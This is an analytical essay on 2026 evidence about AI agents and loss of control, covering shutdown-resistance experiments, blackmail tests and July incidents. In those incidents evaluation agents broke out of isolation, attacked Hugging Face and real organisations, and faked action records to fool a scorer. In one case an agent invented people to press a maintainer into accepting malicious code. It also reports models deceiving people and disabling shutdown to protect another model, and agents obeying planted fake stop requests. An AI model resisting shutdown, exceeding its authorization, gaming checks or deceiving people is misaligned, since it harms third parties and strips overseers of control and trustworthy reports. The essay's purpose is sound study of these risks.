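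*Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) reports that in November, specially trained versions of Qwen, a family of models that anyone can download, still sometimes resorted to blackmail. The larger version blackmailed somebody in 13 of 120 runs when its instructions gave it no goal. Telling it that the mailbox was live made no clear difference, with blackmail in 8, 13 or 20 of 120 runs depending on where the statement appeared. Of the four goals tested, only an instruction to put results above ethics raised the rate. Following such an instruction doesn't show that a system has dangerous goals of its own, but the 13 runs without a goal need another explanation.

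### Which systems stop when told to

Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous AI behaviour, tested more directly whether models resist being shut down. According to Thorstad, its researchers had thirteen models work through a list of maths problems, running a command to fetch each new one. Partway through, a message warned the models that the next use of the command would shut them down. The researchers counted it as resistance if a model still managed to answer further problems. The three most capable models (OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, and xAI's Grok 4) resisted between 88% and 95% of the time.

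An added instruction to accept shutdown reduced this to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate fell to 2% when the researchers told it that shutdown took priority over any other instruction.

Thorstad doesn't think this shows much about catastrophes. The models were doing sums, so they couldn't have hurt anyone by continuing, and this was one study of one task. He also says the problem lies largely with one model out of thirteen, but that is true only of the runs with the added instruction. Without it, the three best models nearly always resisted, and it isn't reassuring that they were the best ones.

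His strongest objection is that the models may have misunderstood what people wanted. In *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (2025), Rajamanoharan and Nanda of Google DeepMind found that resistance vanished when they made it clear that shutdown took priority over the task. Models told to shut down only after finishing the task always complied. Thorstad adds that resistance also vanished when models were told that the shutdown would wipe them out and make room for a more capable system. A machine trying to survive should have resisted harder on hearing that. Rajamanoharan and Nanda don't rule out self-preservation, but they think this setup has too many complications to provide good evidence of it. A small replication by BlueDot ran the clarified version 100 times on OpenAI's o4-mini and found no resistance.

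In the largest shutdown test so far, *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) inserted a request to stop into records of AI agents in the middle of programming jobs and watched what seven current models did next. The agent could check a digital signature to confirm that the request came from its operator. In 63,000 trials, agents failed to stop 0.8% of the time on one set of tasks, 3.6% on another, and 1.4% in conversations recorded from real programmers at work. The highest failure rate for any model was 11.7%, for Qwen 3.8 27B. Anthropic's Fable 5 almost always stopped.

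When the researchers removed the signature, Fable 5 failed to stop in 23% of trials on the harder tasks, and Qwen in 47.5%. Some of these failures were reasonable, because anybody can type "stop". The researchers also hid fake stop requests in files the agents had to read, which the agents should have ignored. Gemini 3.1 Pro obeyed 26 of 32 fakes, while Qwen obeyed none. But doubt about the sender can't explain every failure to stop, because in the programmers' conversations, about three fifths of the refusals came after the agent had checked the signature and learned that it was genuine.

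The agents' stated reasons were mostly about work, such as that the task came first or that they had nearly finished. When told in a message that the budget was almost gone and that it should stop, a model called Kimi K3 decided that it had "to quickly apply the fix before running out of budget". Biyani and colleagues point out that stated reasons don't establish what drives an agent. On one set of tasks, more than half of the refusals came with no reason.

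Their most useful result, which doesn't depend on what the agents said, is that in all three sets of trials agents resisted least when they were told that somebody had cancelled the task. In the programmers' conversations, they resisted 0.3% of the time, compared with 2.7% after a plain order to stop. This is what we would expect if the agents resisted because they wanted to finish their work, since cancelling the task leaves nothing to finish. It would give a machine that wants to keep running no reason to give in.

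In one study that doesn't fit this pattern, researchers at two University of California campuses gave seven models a task that would cause the shutdown of another AI model. All seven acted to save the other model, for example by deceiving people, disabling the shutdown or copying the model elsewhere (working paper described in Fortune, April 2026). Eagerness to finish the task can't be the reason, because they put protecting the other model ahead of the task. They may have picked this up from stories about loyalty in human writing, but it would still be a problem for anyone who needed the shutdown to work.

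Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, reviewed 19 studies of this kind on models released up to mid-2025. They judged loss of control "weakly plausible", meaning that the evidence leans that way but has serious flaws. They did not estimate how likely it is. No study did well on whether its results would carry over to real use. They added that some studies may never do well on this, because nobody can responsibly release a system to see whether it spreads.

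### A break-in that couldn't raise the score

The incidents of July 2026 partly filled that gap, because the computers and people involved were real. OpenAI was measuring its agents' hacking skills with a test called ExploitGym. Each agent had to break into a piece of software through one specified weakness and bring back a hidden code. OpenAI meant the agents to work separately and without the internet. But according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), 198 of the 898 tasks had not been solved by any model it had tried, and agents stuck on these began leaving messages for one another in a shared store of software packages. They also found a way onto the internet.

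METR and Redwood Research sent three people to OpenAI to find out what the agents had done. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week. About 700 of them attacked Hugging Face, a company that stores AI models and data for other people.

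Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the hidden code for any task, so they didn't need to steal the answers. But some had read a research paper about the test and came to believe that an automated scorer would check how they had got the code. They hoped to find something at Hugging Face that would help them fool it. Of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, 97 showed an interest in the scorer and 89 in finding solutions or records of earlier attempts. OpenAI's scorer made no such check, so the agents could have submitted their codes on the first day and passed.

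The agents often wrote that the attack went beyond what anyone had authorized. One refused to take part for that reason. Another vetoed a plan to email a researcher for access to his data because it would be manipulative. But these objections rarely changed what the agents did, and the agents very rarely considered telling a human. One reasoned that the attack was out of scope, then went ahead because its task was impossible and its peers were doing it.

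The agents also looked for ways to falsify the records of their own actions in order to fool the scorer. About 7% of the transcripts contain faked entries, all of them small tests. In a summary of the findings, Greenblatt (2026) says the agents rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's account, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and had been somewhat cautious.

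The way the agents treated one another is harder to explain as each agent pursuing its own score. Some agreed to ruin their own chances so that others could learn from the result, and one coordinator asked a volunteer to confirm that it accepted "permadeath". This counts against the idea that they were trying to survive. Their cooperation is also relevant to whether machines could act as one side. Karnofsky assumed that machines would cooperate, and Goldstein imagined them building something like a government over time. Within four days, these agents had coordinators, recruiters, vetoes and a system of signed messages. But they also got in each other's way, and some complained that others had ignored their requests to pause.

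OpenAI thinks the models learned some of this behavior in training. It had trained models to work in teams on certain tasks. It found that unauthorized communication and attempts to access hidden files and settings became more common during a training run that contributed to the main model, and that some of the cheating had earned rewards.

The investigators had six days to review about 1,300 very long transcripts, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to do most of the reading. Copies of the same model had taken part in the attack, and the investigators say they can't rule out that it misled them.

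### Real targets in pretend exercises

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to check its own tests. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs and found six in which a model had broken into the systems of real organizations. Three organizations were affected. The models were supposed to attack fictional companies. Anthropic had told them that they had no internet access, but they did have it because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the firm that ran the tests.

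The three models involved reacted differently to signs that their targets were real. Claude Opus 4.7 recognized in all four of its runs that it was inside a real company's systems, and kept going. Mythos 5 reasoned early on that publishing a malicious software package would be a real attack if the internet was real, but then convinced itself that it wasn't, partly because it took the date, 2026, as proof that the situation was staged. After working hard to open the necessary accounts, it published the package, which ran on 15 real computers. An experimental model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company, but stopped when it concluded that the company was real.

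Anthropic says it saw no evidence of a model pursuing a goal of its own, and calls the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. That conclusion is convenient for Anthropic, which made the models. It fits the last two cases well enough but is less convincing for Opus 4.7, which had identified the systems as real.

The UK AI Security Institute's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs in which the institute gave seven models a hacking challenge. It deliberately gave them internet access, with the developers' filters off. In 10 runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorized actions against real people or organizations. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

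In the most serious case, an agent tried to slip malicious code into a public software project. A volunteer who maintained the project had to approve the change, so the agent invented several people to press for approval. When somebody challenged it in public, it edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless. The maintainer refused the change. AISI found no resulting harm, but says that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided.

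AISI accepts much of the blame. A mistake in the instructions led some agents to believe they couldn't solve the challenge without breaking the rules. But agents behaved the same way in other runs where they had everything they needed to solve it within the rules. AISI isn't sure when the agents knew they were dealing with real people. None tried to escape its test machine or attack AISI.

### Was any of it conflict?

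Some of the harm came from indifference. In early July, OpenAI's agents used the shared store of software packages so heavily that it stopped working, and they would have done the same even if nobody else had needed it.

The attack on Hugging Face is harder to classify, but it was a small conflict by the definition used here. The agents had to defeat the company's security, even though they had nothing against the company and would have looked for clues wherever they expected to find them. The campaign to get past the maintainer was also a conflict, as were the Opus 4.7 runs once the model knew where it was. The other two cases at Anthropic are closer to accidents, because those models mostly believed that their victims were fictional.

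These incidents involved little competition. The agents tried to get data and passwords that people had, but copying a file doesn't take it from its owner, and nobody else was trying to get the scorer's secrets.

None of this was a conflict with humanity, and the agents were nowhere near as powerful as the humans. AISI ended all its runs within an hour of the first alarm. Hugging Face locked the remaining agents out, and one of them mistook the lockout for an overloaded service and waited. The humans took much longer to notice the agents' activity than to respond to it. Eleven days passed between the first messages of July and the alert that led OpenAI to the agents. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company had missed several earlier signs. In late May, one of its teams had seen agents using a message board, but the people who dealt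 with the breakdown in July didn't know what that meant.

### Grounding the fleet

The companies responded by pausing some of their work. OpenAI locked away the main model and delayed its largest training runs. In "Path to Astra", published in September, it said it had paused some training for two weeks and held back its biggest planned run until 28 August. Anthropic stopped all its hacking tests on 23 July, and said on 31 August that it had also paused the riskier parts of its training for several weeks. OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), an incident database entry with an AI-written summary, also records a temporary halt in training.

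The Press Trust of India reported that an agent in training got around OpenAI's internet filter on September 20, and that OpenAI then paused all other training and tool use for its most capable models. On September 28, Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that OpenAI had shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which hadn't reliably stayed within its authorized limits in internal tests.

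Humans who feared that machines would overtake them might do exactly these things, but companies take similar steps to make their products safe. An airline grounds its planes after a crash because it wants to fly them again. Locking away an existing model does count as disabling it, but a food company does much the same with a bad batch. The two motives lead to different conditions for resuming. A company with a faulty product resumes when it has fixed the fault, while people worried about a power shift would hesitate even if the machines behaved perfectly, since better machines would still weaken their position. OpenAI said that it would resume training once it was confident in its safeguards, and it began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, less than a week after restarting its biggest run, which looks more like product safety than fear of a power shift.

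The calls for a slower pace are closer to the other motive, because they are about how fast machines gain abilities. In "We Must Pace the Frontier", published on 12 September, Amodei asked AI companies to coordinate on the speed of progress and governments to cooperate. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed. OpenAI had already written in August of "pacing capabilities when needed" to keep its safeguards ahead of the risks. President Trump refused, saying in late September that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes" and vowing never to "stifle" AI, according to CBS News and the Associated Press. On 29 September he and six technology companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls and outside auditors.

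Some of the machines' owners asked for a slower pace, which one wouldn't expect if owners were the people least likely to want the machines stopped. The government best placed to impose a slower pace declined to do so. The owners' request committed them to little, though. The only step Anthropic took on its own, which OpenAI promised to match, was to let outside evaluators work inside the company.

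### What would tell the two readings apart?

People who see the July incidents as the start of a conflict mostly accept the same facts as people who see them as badly run tests. The first group can say that systems far short of superintelligence broke rules they understood, invented people to deceive a real person, and worked together to get around safeguards. The second group can say that humans trained the systems to hack, switched off their filters, gave them tasks that may have been impossible, and left a gap in security.

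The second account may well be right about the cause, but that wouldn't make the first one wrong. An agent that attacks a company to pass a test is the same sort of machine as Russell's coffee robot, which acted without malice. For the future, it matters more whether the agents have goals that outlast the task. An agent whose only goal is a high score on its present task has no reason to hide its strength for years and turn on people later.

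Researchers could test whether impossible tasks caused the behaviour by giving agents solvable tasks and clear limits. If impossible tasks were the cause, the behaviour should disappear. OpenAI's figures support this explanation, since 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board were among the 198 that no model had ever solved. AISI's runs count against it, because some of its agents broke the rules when they didn't need to.

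Another test is to cancel the task after an agent has obtained something useful. Suppose it has stolen some passwords, and its operators then tell it that the task is over and the score is final. An agent that cared only about the task would abandon the passwords, so one that hid them or kept using them would have some other goal. Agents rarely resisted when Biyani and colleagues cancelled their tasks, which suggests that most current agents would abandon the passwords. It is less clear what the agents on the message board would do, because some kept helping the others after giving up on their own score. Testing them would require cancelling every agent's task and seeing whether the messages stopped.

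It would also help to know whom the agents were trying to fool. Deceiving the people who could shut an agent down, when this didn't help with its task, would be much stronger evidence of an aim against humans than cheating by tricking a scorer. According to The Decoder, METR has said that investigators should ask whether agents took steps to deceive people, whether they would have done something more severe in other circumstances, and whether particular training runs caused the behaviour. The investigation at OpenAI covered only the first of these questions.

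A patient machine that expected to be watched could pass all of these tests, so they are better at exposing an aim against humans than at ruling one out. In July the investigators had the advantage of reading the agents' private reasoning, which the agents hadn't tried to disguise even while looking for ways to falsify everything else. One of them wondered whether anybody was recording its thoughts and guessed that perhaps nobody was.
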